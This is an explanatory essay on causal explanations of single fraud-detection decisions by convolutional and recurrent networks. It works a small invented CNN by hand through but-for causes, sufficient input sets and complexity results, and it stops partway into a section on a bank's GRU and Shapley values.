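# Causal explanation of single decisions by convolutional and recurrent neural networks, with fraud detection as the example

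## The two kinds of network, the blocked payment and what a causal explanation is

Neural networks are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers fitted to past examples, whereas older programs follow rules that somebody wrote. Banks use them, among other tools, to decide in a fraction of a second whether a payment looks like fraud. A causal explanation of one such decision would identify the facts about the payment, or the steps inside the network, that led to the decision, and what would have happened if they had been different. Such an explanation is hard to get because, although anyone with access to the network can repeat its arithmetic exactly, most people who look at the arithmetic can't make sense of it.

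A customer makes five card payments in a row. The first four go through, but the bank blocks the fifth, and she calls to ask why. *The accuracy versus interpretability trade-off in fraud detection model* (Nesvijevskaia, Ouillade and colleagues, 2021) lists people whose payments were wrongly suspended among those who want reasons from a bank, along with anti-money-laundering authorities and courts.

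Suppose first that the bank has a written rule to block any payment over 500 euros made from a phone that is new to the account. The clerk finds that the payment was for 740 euros and that the phone first appeared that morning, and these two facts fully explain the block. If the amount had been 500 euros or less, or if the customer had used her old phone, the payment would have gone through. In 2021 Nesvijevskaia and colleagues described fixed rules like this, which staff adjust by hand, as the usual way of raising alerts. They also wrote that such rules let too much fraud pass or stop too many honest customers.

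Now suppose a trained network made the decision. It took the amount and the phone as inputs, multiplied them by other numbers and added the results to others, but no line in the network contains "large amount and new phone". To see why, we need to know what arithmetic the network does.

### What the networks compute

The basic operation is a weighted sum. The network multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a fixed number called the bias. With inputs 3 and 1, weights 0.5 and 2 and a bias of −1, the result is 0.5 × 3 + 2 × 1 − 1 = 2.5. Many networks then apply ReLU, the function max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Here 2.5 stays the same, but −2.5 would become 0. This matters for causal explanation because, as long as a sum stays below zero, changing its inputs doesn't change the number that ReLU passes on.

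A layer is a set of such sums, each computed from the same inputs but with its own weights. Its results are the inputs of the next layer. Stacking layers would be pointless without ReLU or a similar function, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. The last layer produces a single number, the score, and the bank blocks the payment if the score exceeds a threshold.

Training software sets the weights, which start out random. It runs past payments through the network, compares each score with the label "fraud" or "not fraud", and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. After training, the weights and biases, together called parameters, stay fixed.

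An online textbook chapter, the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Sequential models and representation learning*, builds both kinds of network in code, on simulated card payments. Each history contains five payments, like our customer's. Each payment has 15 input variables: its amount, whether it was made at night, whether it was made on a weekend, how many payments the customer made over the last one, seven and thirty days, how large those payments were on average, and six numbers about the terminal. One history is 5 × 15 = 75 numbers.

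A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small sets of weights, called filters, along the payment history. A filter in the Handbook's network covers two neighbouring payments, so it has 30 weights and a bias. It produces one number for payments one and two, another for payments two and three, and so on, using the same weights each time. Such a filter might come to respond to a sudden jump in amount wherever it occurs in the history. The network has 100 filters. A pooling step keeps only the largest number each filter produced, and two ordinary layers turn these 100 numbers into a score. A count from the published code gives 13,301 parameters and 25,100 multiplications to score one payment.

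A recurrent neural network (RNN) takes the payments one at a time. It carries along a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes the events so far, and computes a new one at each event. In the simplest form,

hₜ = f(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

where xₜ is the current payment, hₜ₋₁ the hidden state after the previous one, W and U are tables of weights, b holds the biases and f is a simple function in the role of ReLU. The same W and U serve at every step. The Handbook's version, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), adds gates that regulate how much of the old state survives. It has a hidden state of 100 numbers and, again counting from the code, 57,001 parameters. Only the last hidden state goes on to the layers that compute the score, so the amount of the customer's first payment reaches the score after four further rounds of mixing with other numbers. The Handbook itself remarks that this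 makes it hard to identify what each part of the history contributed to a given prediction.

### Where both kinds stand in 2026

Convolutional and recurrent networks are not the newest methods in fraud detection. *ID2Pattern* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the payment company Ant International, outlines the history. Early systems fed hand-made statistics, such as the number of payments in the last hour, into boosted trees, which are long series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. Networks for sequences came next, along with graph networks, which link accounts, devices and merchants and pass information along the links. The newest systems are transformers, which compare the events in a history directly with one another instead of summarising them one by one in a hidden state. Developers first train them on huge numbers of unlabelled payments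 and then adapt them to fraud detection. *CADENCE* (2026) lists several, including PRAGMA, which was trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users.

The strongest published evidence for the new models is a live test at the same company. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*, split payments at random between a new model and two production systems, one of them built from boosted trees. The new model has about 7 billion parameters and combines transformers with a graph network. In the first stage, all three only scored the traffic. The 0.5% of payments that the new model scored highest included 29.79% of the payments that later proved bad, compared with 7.39% for the boosted trees. Over the whole test, from June to October 2026, the new model's loss rate was 37.88% lower. These are the company's own figures, and the test did not include a plain CNN or a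 plain RNN.

The older kinds of network have not disappeared, however. *TREASURE* (2025), which presents a transformer from the card company Visa, describes recurrent networks as "commonly employed in transaction models" and compares its own model with them. In November 2025 Visa was still working towards full deployment of the transformer. In its survey of existing methods, *Prediction of bank transaction fraud using TabNet an adaptive deep learning architecture* (2026) lists CNNs for unusual spending patterns and RNNs for payment histories. When Han and colleagues compared six models on synthetic card data from IBM, a hybrid of a transformer and an LSTM came third by average precision, ahead of the all-transformer design of *TransactionGPT* (2025). Average precision measures how well a model ranks fraud above honest payments. Banks thus plausibly still run CNNs and RNNs, and these models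 are small enough to take apart by hand, which nobody could do with 7 billion parameters.

### Four questions in one "why"

The customer's question is really four questions, and it is easy to answer one of them while believing one has answered another.

She may want to know what change would have let the fifth payment go through. An answer such as "an amount below 310 euros" is a counterfactual explanation. The bank can find one by rerunning the network on changed inputs, without examining its internal computations.

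She may want to know the internal steps by which the network got from her payments to the score. A complete record of these steps exists in principle, and for the Handbook's CNN it includes all 25,100 multiplications. A description in terms of features would be preferable, where features are properties that the network computes for itself, such as a jump in amounts.

Or she may want to know why the network came to work this way, and those causes lie in its training. The Handbook's CNN was trained on 66,928 payments 21 times over, in batches of 64, so its weights were adjusted about 22,000 times. The bank may have blocked her payment partly because of a fraud on a stranger's card, and partly because of the random numbers from which the weights started.

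Most likely, though, she means that the payment was honest. The network has no access to whether it was fraud, only to traces such as a new phone. Zhao and colleagues give a sudden switch to a new device after long use of an old one as a possible sign that somebody has taken over the account, but the customer may just have bought a new phone. The bank may never find out for certain, since some frauds are discovered late or not at all and have the wrong label in the data, as Nesvijevskaia and colleagues point out. So an explanation of the score can be correct even when the decision was a mistake.

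These questions hardly need separating for the written rule. Its two comparisons are both the internal steps and the list of things that could have been different, and one can ask the analyst who wrote the rule why it exists. With a network, each question needs its own method, and a good answer to one may leave the others unanswered.

### What counts as a cause

Of the fairly exact accounts of what "cause" means, the interventionist account fits networks best. The philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed somewhat different versions of it. Roughly, X is a cause of Y if setting X to a different value from outside, without disturbing anything else, would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this with a barometer. The needle's fall predicts a storm well because air pressure causes both, but setting the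 needle by hand doesn't change the weather.

Pearl describes a system as a set of equations, one for each variable. An intervention on X deletes the equation that normally determines X, puts "X = x" in its place and leaves every other equation alone. Woodward's conditions guard against cheating: the intervention must not affect Y by some route that bypasses X, as a pill does through the placebo effect, and must not share a cause with Y. The effect of changing X from x′ to x is then the difference

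Y(set X = x, in circumstances B) − Y(set X = x′, in circumstances B).

The formula includes the circumstances B because the same change can have different effects in different circumstances. In a network with ReLU, for example, a hundred euros more may raise the score after one payment history but have no effect after another, where the sum it feeds into stays below zero and ReLU still outputs zero.

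A neural network is close to an ideal case for this account. Every weighted sum is an equation that the network's owner knows exactly, and anyone with access can change any number, recompute the rest and compare the results. In medicine or economics, by contrast, the equations are guesses and interventions are expensive. An RNN also fits the account if we treat the hidden state after each payment as a separate variable.

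Some of the 75 input numbers depend on one another. For example, the amount of the fourth payment also goes into the daily average that accompanies the fifth. Changing the amount but not the average is a well-defined intervention on the network, but no customer could have produced the resulting history. It therefore doesn't help the customer whose payment was blocked to learn that the bank would have accepted it with that history.

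The discussion so far covers what X can do to Y, but the customer asks about something that has already happened. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) separates general statements, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from statements about actual causes, such as the claim that David's smoking gave him cancer last year. The standard test for an actual cause is the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls it perhaps the most widely used test in cases about injury and damage. In terms of interventions, X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and setting X to some other value x′ would have prevented the outcome.

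The but-for test fails when an event has more than one sufficient cause, which is called overdetermination. Suppose an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest and lightning strikes it as well, and either alone would have burnt it down. The forest would still have burnt without the match or without the lightning, so by the but-for test neither caused the fire, which is absurd.

The repair of Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, is to run the test under altered conditions. Suppose there had been no lightning: now the fire does depend on the match, so the match is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the lightning. Further clauses limit which alterations one may make, since with enough freedom almost anything would come out as a cause of anything. Those clauses ran into counterexamples, and Halpern's version of 2015 is stricter and simpler. A set of facts is an actual cause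 of an outcome if

- the facts and the outcome both occurred;
- changing those facts would have removed the outcome, possibly while some other variables stay frozen at the values they actually had;
- no smaller part of the set passes the same test.

Match and lightning now form one cause together, and each is part of that cause. If the fire had needed both, each would have been a cause by itself. Freezing facts matters when one cause takes effect before another can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock did not in fact hit the bottle. If we freeze that fact and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays intact, so Suzy's throw was the cause, not Billy's.

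Halpern writes the equation of the forest fire as F = max(L, M), with 1 for "happened" and 0 for "didn't", and the pooling step of a CNN also takes a maximum. Suppose one filter responds to jumps in amount and the customer's history contains two, one larger than the other, each enough to push the score over the threshold. If only one jump were smoothed out, the bank would still block the payment, so neither jump is a but-for cause. On Halpern's definition the two together are the cause, unless the causal model also includes a variable for which jump the pooling step let through. With that variable, the case has the same structure as the Suzy and Billy example, and the larger jump alone is the cause.

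The answer changes with the choice of variables, which Halpern and Pearl accept. They hold that every causal claim is relative to a model, and that people already argue in court over which model represents the situation better. A bank faces this choice if, for example, it sets the threshold to stop the top 0.5% of payments. Other customers' scores then help determine whether hers falls above the threshold, and somebody has to decide whether to treat those scores as causes or as background.

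*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern and Pearl family of definitions by far the most influential, but also reports severe criticism and dozens of papers that try to improve on it. Halpern himself knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one and would settle for a useful one. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) still builds on his 2015 version of the definition. Applying the definition can require a impractical amount of computation, because overdetermination makes it necessary to test sets of facts as well as single facts, and 75 input numbers have 2⁷⁵ subsets, or about 4 × 10²².

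### The claim in two strengths

People often call neural networks black boxes, meaning that nobody can explain their decisions. The strong form of this complaint is that a network's single decision has no causal explanation, because there is only arithmetic and nothing in it counts as a cause. The weak form is that an explanation exists, but there may be none short enough for the customer, or at least an investigator at the bank, to follow and check.

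The definitions above count against the strong form. A network is a system of equations in Pearl's sense, and unless it blocks every payment whatever the inputs, some change to her history would have let the fifth payment through, so the block has causes. A defender of the strong form would have to reject the interventionist account or require more of an explanation than true statements about causes, for instance that its terms mean something to the person who asked. That requirement is reasonable, and I think most people who ask "why" expect it to be met, but it changes the question from whether causes exist to whether there are words for them.

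That demand is reasonable, and it is probably part of what most people mean by "why", but it changes the question from whether causes exist to whether there are words for them.

The weak form is harder to settle. Halpern and Pearl describe an explanation, very roughly, as a minimal set of events that suffices to cause the outcome even for someone unsure of the actual situation. A minimal set can still be large, because minimal means only that no event can be removed from it. One short, correct explanation of a single decision would refute the strong form but not the weak form, since the next decision may have no such explanation. Failing to find a short explanation also proves little, because someone may find one later. Length can at least be counted. The written rule needed two comparisons and the Handbook's CNN needs 25,100 multiplications, and the dispute is over whether the decision on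 a given payment has a true and useful explanation of intermediate length.

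## A blocked payment worked by hand through a small convolutional network

The network in this example is invented, including its weights, which are round numbers so that readers can check the steps with pencil and paper. It follows the layout of the Fraud Detection Handbook's CNN, but with two input variables per payment instead of 15 and two filters instead of 100, and the pooled values go straight into the score. It has 13 parameters, four of which are zero.

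Each payment has an amount a, in multiples of what the customer usually spends, and a flag d, which is 1 if the device was new to the account that week and 0 otherwise.

| Payment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount (a) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| New-device flag (d) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Filter J responds to jumps in the amount. For each pair of neighbouring payments it computes ReLU(next a − a − 1), so only the part of an increase above 1 counts. The first pair gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The second gives 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, the third gives 1 − 4 − 1 = −4, which becomes 0, and the last gives 5 − 1 − 1 = 3. So J = (0, 2, 0, 3).

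Filter D computes ReLU(d + next d − 1.5). Since flags are 0 or 1, this exceeds zero only if both payments came from a new device, and D = (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5). Pooling keeps 3 from J and 0.5 from D, and the last step is

score = max J + 6 × max D − 3.5 = 3 + 3 − 3.5 = 2.5.

The threshold is 0, so the bank blocks the payment. Both filters were necessary, because with either at zero the score would have been 3 − 3.5 = −0.5.

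### Resetting the inputs

To find causes, we can set inputs to ordinary values (amount 1, flag 0) and run the network again. Five of the ten inputs already have these values. That leaves the two large amounts, a₃ and a₅, and the three raised flags, d₃, d₄ and d₅.

| Inputs reset | max J | max D | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | block |
| a₃ | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | block |
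| a₅ | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | block |
| d₃ | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | block |
| d₄ | 3 | 0 | −0.5 | pass |
| d₅ | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | block |
| a₅ and d₅ (the whole fifth payment) | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | block |
| a₃ and a₅ | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | pass |
| d₃ and d₅ | 3 | 0 | −0.5 | pass |

No change to the fifth payment could have prevented the block, although an investigator would probably start there because it is the payment the bank blocked. The bank would still have blocked it if the customer had spent her usual amount from her old phone. The jump from the second payment to the third keeps max J at 2 or more, and the flags of the third and fourth payments keep max D at 0.5, so the score can't fall below 1.5.

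(This makes trouble for the customer's story, in which the first four payments went through. One payment earlier, with an ordinary payment filling the empty first place in the history, the same network would have given the fourth payment a score of 1.5 and blocked that too. We have to suppose that the bank switched the network on between the two.)

Resetting the fourth payment's new-device flag is the only single reset that lifts the block, though the payment was for an ordinary amount and nobody would pick it out as suspicious. The flag matters because filter D needs two new-device payments in a row, and the fourth payment belongs to both such pairs. So "your fourth payment came from a new device" is a correct but-for explanation, but a poor one to give the customer because it leaves out the amounts, without which there would have been no block.

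### Joint causes

Resetting both amounts, a₃ and a₅, lifts the block. Resetting a₃ alone leaves the score unchanged, and resetting a₅ alone lowers it without changing the decision, so single resets would wrongly suggest that the amounts are irrelevant. The block is overdetermined because, given the flags, each jump was large enough by itself to cause it. The third and fifth flags are related in the same way, since either one completes a pair with the fourth.

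This is a practical problem for people who write software to explain networks. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) want to save time by discarding irrelevant inputs in batches, but they warn that two inputs may be "individually irrelevant yet jointly critical". A program that tested a₃ and a₅ separately and then discarded both would produce an explanation that left out the customer's spending.

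Each of the five inputs can be reset or left alone, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations, few enough to try them all. The network blocks the payment in nine of them and passes it in the other 23. Every combination that passes resets d₄, or both a₃ and a₅, or both d₃ and d₅. On Halpern's definition, these three sets of inputs are the actual causes of the block if the causal model contains only the inputs and the score, and ordinary values are the only alternatives.

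Halpern also has a measure of how much each member of a joint cause contributed. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* applies it to the forest fire started by both lightning and an arsonist, and each gets a responsibility of 1/2 in that 2026 paper, because two facts have to change before the forest is saved. By the same rule the fourth flag has responsibility 1, and the other two flags and the two large amounts have 1/2 each. These numbers add up to 3, so they aren't shares of the score. (Shapley values, a common form of attribution, are built to add up.)

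The list of causes gets longer if amounts may take any value. Suppose the second payment had been 2.5 and the fourth 4, and everything else had stayed the same. The amounts would then have been 1, 2.5, 4, 4, 5, and J would have been (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The score would have been 0, which isn't above the threshold, so the payment would have gone through if she had spent more beforehand. So a₂ and a₄ together are also a cause. The resets could not have revealed this, because both amounts were already at their ordinary values.

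The large amounts also don't have to fall all the way to 1; cutting each to 2.5 is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* presents David Lewis's theory, in which a counterfactual is judged by what would happen under the smallest departure from what actually happened. By that standard, switching to ordinary values changes more than it needs to. Ordinary values are convenient and make sense to the customer, but a different choice of alternatives gives different causes.

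Which inputs count as causes also depends on the variables in the causal model. As with Suzy's throw, the larger jump becomes a cause by itself if the model also records which position the pooling step selected and we hold that fact fixed. Here that makes the fifth amount alone a cause. Filter D, however, has a tie at 0.5, which the software must break in a way that has nothing to do with what the customer did. If it takes the earlier position, the third flag is a cause by itself and the fifth is not. If it takes the later position, the reverse is true.

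### An exact formula that misleads

Freezing the winning positions also turns the network into one short formula. Let the tie in D go to the earlier position. Then J contributes a₅ − a₄ − 1, and D contributes 6 × (d₃ + d₄ − 1.5), which is 6d₃ + 6d₄ − 9. Subtracting 3.5 from their sum gives

score = a₅ − a₄ + 6d₃ + 6d₄ − 13.5.

The formula is exact for this payment: 5 − 1 + 6 + 6 − 13.5 = 2.5. It's also easy to read, because it gives the direction and size of each input's effect and omits inputs that played no part in the winning positions. A network of any size built from weighted sums, ReLU and maxima has such a formula for each full input.

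The formula does not reliably show which changes would have let the payment pass. As a₅ falls from 5 to 4, the formula and the network agree, and the score drops from 2.5 to 1.5. At 4, the jump to the third payment is as large as the jump to the fifth. Below 4, the earlier jump is larger, so the network's score stays at 1.5 while the formula keeps falling. The formula reaches 0 at a₅ = 2.5, and at a₅ = 1 it gives 1 − 1 + 6 + 6 − 13.5 = −1.5, a score at which the payment should pass. A bank that relied on the formula would tell the customer that half the amount would have been fine, but the network would have blocked the payment at any amount.

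The formula is less accurate for the flags. If we reset d₃, it predicts −3.5, but the actual score stays at 2.5. If we reset d₄, it again predicts −3.5, but the network gives −0.5. Here the predicted decision is right but the score is too low, because ReLU stops D at zero while the formula lets it go negative. If we break the tie the other way, d₅ replaces d₃ in the formula. The new formula is just as exact for this payment but implies that a different flag mattered.

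The formula correctly predicts the network's decision for 27 of the 32 combinations of resets. In the other five, it predicts that the payment will pass, but the network blocks it. Errors in this direction are unsurprising because the formula contains the winning jump and the winning pair of flags but none of the alternatives that can replace them.

So the formula explains well how the network arrived at 2.5, but it is unreliable for working out what would have changed the decision. The same concern applies to popular attribution methods such as LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, which, according to *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025), assume that the network behaves almost linearly around the input. Here that assumption holds for a small cut in the fifth amount, but fails for the larger cuts a customer is likely to ask about.

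### Inputs that guarantee the block

We can also ask which inputs were enough to ensure the block, rather than what would have lifted it. A set of inputs is sufficient if the network blocks the payment whenever those inputs keep their actual values, whatever values the others take. All ten inputs together are always sufficient, so the interesting sets are the minimal ones, which stop being sufficient if any input is dropped.

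Start with the amounts. If we hold a₂ = 1 and a₃ = 4, filter J has a 2 at that position whatever the other payments are. If we hold a₄ = 1 and a₅ = 5 instead, it has a 3. For the flags, holding d₃ and d₄ at 1 ensures that max D is 0.5, and so does holding d₄ and d₅. Either pair of amounts combined with either pair of flags gives a score of at least 2 + 3 − 3.5 = 1.5. That makes four minimal sets:

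- a₂, a₃, d₃ and d₄
- a₂, a₃, d₄ and d₅
- a₄, a₅, d₃ and d₄
- a₄, a₅, d₄ and d₅

None of them can lose a member. Without a₂, for instance, all the other payments might have been for 4 as well, in which case there would be no jump.

The four sets are equally long, and each is a complete and correct justification of the block, so the bank could send the customer any of them. One doesn't mention the fifth payment, while another covers only the last two payments. If two employees sent her different sets, both letters would be true, but she would reasonably suspect that somebody was making things up.

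Real image classifiers also have several sufficient sets. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) searched combinations of image patches for small groups on which VGGNet, a well-known CNN, was about as confident as on the whole picture. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) ran a similar search on 5,000 photographs, each cut into 49 patches. A group counted if the network kept at least 90% of its original confidence. About 30% of the photographs had more than one minimal group, even when groups could share at most one patch. Most pairs of the four sets for our payment share more than one element, so a limit this strict probably makes the 30% figure understate how often there are several sufficient sets.

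The sufficient sets also explain the joint causes found earlier. Any change that lifts the block must alter at least one input in every sufficient set, because any set left intact would guarantee the block. The fourth flag is in all four sets, so changing it alone can lift the block. To lift the block by changing only amounts, one has to change a₂ or a₃ and also a₄ or a₅. That gives four pairs, including the odd one in which the customer spends more.

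How large a sufficient set has to be depends on what the other inputs may do. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, distinguish three requirements, all of which we can try on this network:

- *Robust* sufficiency demands that the decision hold for every value of the other inputs within some range. The four sets above meet it with no limit on the amounts.
- *Baseline* sufficiency demands only that the decision hold when the other inputs take fixed neutral values. With amount 1 and flag 0 as the baseline, three inputs are enough, for example a₅, d₄ and d₅, because a₄ would be 1 anyway.
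- *Probabilistic* sufficiency demands that the decision hold with some minimum probability when the other inputs are random. Suppose that we hold a₄, a₅ and d₄, let coin tosses decide the other flags, and keep the other amounts between 1 and 5. The network then blocks the payment if d₃ or d₅ is 1, or, failing that, if d₁ and d₂ both are. The probability is 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16, or about 81%.

The weaker requirements give shorter explanations but also weaker guarantees. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) gives an example in which part of a photograph, with the rest masked, was enough for a network to answer "ladybug". Restoring just 20 more pixels of the photograph changed the answer to a kind of newt, so the part guaranteed the answer "ladybug" only while the rest stayed masked.

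### Finding the smallest set

We can find our network's sufficient sets by inspection, or at worst by checking all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets of the inputs. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied how the work grows for networks in general. They considered layered ReLU networks with yes-or-no inputs and asked whether, given a network, an input and a number k, there is a sufficient set with at most k members.

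For a single weighted sum, one can quickly find out whether some set of k inputs is sufficient for the decision by ranking the inputs by how strongly each pushes towards it and checking whether the top k are enough. For networks with hidden layers, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. With problems in the class NP, finding a solution may take extremely long, but a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Here the check is also hard, because confirming that a set is sufficient means ruling out every combination of the remaining inputs that would change the decision. Even with a machine that solved any NP problem instantly, one would still face a search of the NP kind, using the machine once to check each candidate set.

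The proof relies on the fact that networks can compute logical functions, as ours does. Filter D is positive only if both flags are 1, so it acts as a logical AND, and taking the maximum over positions acts as an OR. Barceló and colleagues show that ReLU networks can reproduce any logical circuit with only a modest increase in size. Explaining the decisions of ReLU networks is therefore at least as hard as certain problems about logical formulas that were already known to be very hard.

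The theorem concerns the worst case over all such networks as they grow, so it doesn't show that any particular bank's network is hard to explain. It also assumes, as nearly all computer scientists do, that the hard complexity classes really are harder than the easy ones. The theorem isn't about the length of the answer. Every decision has a smallest sufficient set, and a very long search for it may end with three inputs. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on the worst case as a limitation of their work, and they don't claim that complexity is the right definition of interpretability.

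The result also applies to CNNs in general. A filter as wide as the whole history is an ordinary fully connected layer, so CNNs include the networks in the theorem. Networks whose first layer has only narrow filters, such as the Handbook's, are more restricted, and the theorem does not show whether they are easier to explain.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur later extended the result from yes-or-no inputs to continuous ones, such as amounts. They also showed that the problem is NP-complete under the weaker requirement of baseline sufficiency. Checking a set then takes only one run of the network, and the difficulty is the number of sets. For n inputs, even guaranteeing a robust set within a factor of nearly √n of the smallest is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. With 10,000 inputs that factor is about 100, so the problem stays this hard even if a method is allowed to return 1,000 inputs where 10 would do.

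Whether a whole network is harder to explain than one decision depends on what the explanation must guarantee. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) looked for sets of inputs that determine the decision for every possible case, and found that checking such a set is hard even for a single weighted sum, where the check for one decision is easy. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) required only that the inputs determine the decision with high probability on average over a fixed collection of data. It proved that a minimal set can then be found in a reasonable time for any model, including a neural network. Finding a minimal set with the same kind of guarantee for one decision remains NP-hard. A bank could thus more easily learn which inputs usually determine the network's decisions than which ones determined its decision for this customer.

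### Settling for a minimal set

A minimal set need not be the smallest possible, and finding one doesn't require searching through all subsets. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues describe the usual method, which starts with all the inputs, tries releasing them one at a time, and keeps an input only if releasing it would break the guarantee. This takes one check per input, so ten for our network and 75 for the Handbook's.

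The result depends on the order in which we release the payments. In our example, we end with a₄, a₅, d₄ and d₅ if we go from the first payment to the last, and with a₂, a₃, d₃ and d₄ if we go from the last to the first. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that the order affects both the size and the content of the result, and that choosing a good order requires knowing which inputs matter, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

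Each check still has to cover infinitely many possible inputs. Programs do this by calculating with ranges. In one example from Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, a toy network chooses between two classes. Two of its three inputs stay fixed, and the third may be anything from 0 to 1. They carry that range through the layers and find that the winning class scores between 46 and 55, and the other between 15 and 22. The ranges don't overlap, so the third input can't change the decision. In bigger networks the calculated ranges tend to be wider than the true ones, so a program may fail to confirm that a set of inputs is sufficient even when it is.

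The computing time rises steeply. On pictures of traffic signs, the one-by-one method took Bassan, Elboher and colleagues an average of 23,504 seconds per picture, about six and a half hours. They cut this to 10,235 seconds, nearly three hours, by first merging parts of the network that behave alike. They also tried two faster methods, Anchors and SIS, which test only a sample of the possible inputs. On 100 pictures from each of three collections, at most 25% of the sets these methods produced were sufficient, and in one case none were.

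The guaranteed explanations aren't short, either. For a small CNN that reads handwritten digits, Boumazouza and colleagues' combined method found minimal sets averaging about 114 of the 784 pixels, in 34 seconds. These sets guarantee the decision only if each of the other pixels changes by no more than 0.05. For traffic signs, the average was about 322 pixels. Pixels are a poor comparison for payments, since a single pixel means much less than a single amount, and an explanation from a network with 75 inputs can include at most 75. But if a guaranteed explanation of a blocked payment included 30 or 40 inputs, the customer couldn't use it and an investigator would struggle to.

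### More filters, more layers

Adding filters doesn't make every kind of explanation worse. Suppose the invented network has a third filter, L, which computes ReLU(next a − 4) to detect very large amounts, and its maximum is added to the score. The fifth payment produces a 1, which raises the score from 2.5 to 3.5.

With the extra filter, no single reset lifts the block. If the fourth flag is 0, the score is 3 + 0 + 1 − 3.5 = 0.5, and the bank still blocks the payment. The decision had one but-for cause in the old network and now has none. The smallest changes that lift the block are pairs, such as a₅ with d₄. The shortest sufficient set, however, has shrunk from four inputs to two. Holding a₄ = 1 and a₅ = 5 makes J contribute at least 3 and L at least 1, so their total exceeds 3.5 whatever the flags are.

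With 100 filters, one pattern can substitute for another in many more ways, so tests that remove one input at a time are less reliable. The exact formula is still easy to compute, but it tends to hold over a smaller range of input changes because the winner can change at any of 100 pooling steps instead of two.

The Fraud Detection Handbook describes an optional second convolutional layer with 50 filters, each of which takes in the results of all 100 earlier filters at two neighbouring positions. One number in that layer therefore depends on three payments, and the middle payment affects it by two routes, through its pair with the payment before it and its pair with the payment after it. Resetting an input still takes one run of the network. However, the ranges that programs use to confirm sufficient sets become looser with depth, which Boumazouza and colleagues acknowledge as a limit of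 their method. They did produce sets guaranteed to be sufficient for a deeper network that classifies small photographs, where exact methods alone were not feasible, but they could not prove that the sets were minimal.

In theory, depth has a limited effect on how hard a network's decisions are to explain. Barceló and colleagues note that their hardness results already hold for a small, fixed number of layers. They found a difference between shallow and deep networks only for the problem of changing a decision by altering as few inputs as possible. Even that result requires a finer measure of difficulty, a limit on the precision of the weights and an unproven assumption about the measure. Under those conditions, the problem is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, and the Handbook's CNN has 3.

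## A bank's recurrent network for detecting account takeover

In an account takeover, a criminal gets into somebody else's bank account and moves money out. Honest customers also change passwords, log in and make transfers, so each step can look ordinary by itself, and a detector has to consider the order of events. Feedzai, which makes fraud detection software for banks, had a recurrent network for this task. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) used it in *TimeSHAP* to test a new method for explaining single decisions. Papers from 2026 still compare their methods with TimeSHAP.

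### The gated recurrent unit

The core of Feedzai's network is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. At each event it computes

zₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁)

rₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂)

cₜ = tanh(W₃xₜ + U₃(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b₃)

hₜ = zₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) ⊙ cₜ

As before, xₜ is the current event and hₜ the hidden state. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The list cₜ is a proposal for the new hidden state, and rₜ regulates how much of the old state goes into that proposal. The last line mixes old and new. Where z is 0.9, the new state consists of 90% of the old value and 10% of the proposal. (Some textbooks swap z and 1 − z.)

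Suppose the hidden state is a single number, z is always 0.9, and r is 0, so that the past affects each new state only through the 0.9 of the previous state that is kept. If a password change raises the state by 1, then 0.9 of that increase remains after the next event and 0.81 after the second. After 10 events 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 remains, and after 50 events about 0.005. If real GRUs worked like this, one could calculate how much an old event still mattered by counting the events since.

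But the network computes a new z at every event from that event and the current hidden state, so no event has a fixed influence. Suppose a login gives z = 0.99 and a transfer to a new recipient gives z = 0.1. After ten logins, the password change retains 0.90 of its effect, but after nine logins and one transfer it retains only 0.09. Resetting the transfer would remove the transfer's own contribution to the score and restore most of the password change's effect.

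### Shapley values, and why they differ from the but-for test

When the effect of each event depends on the others, one option is to average each event's effect over many combinations of the others. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this kind of averaging in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee used it as the basis for SHAP, a family of attribution methods.

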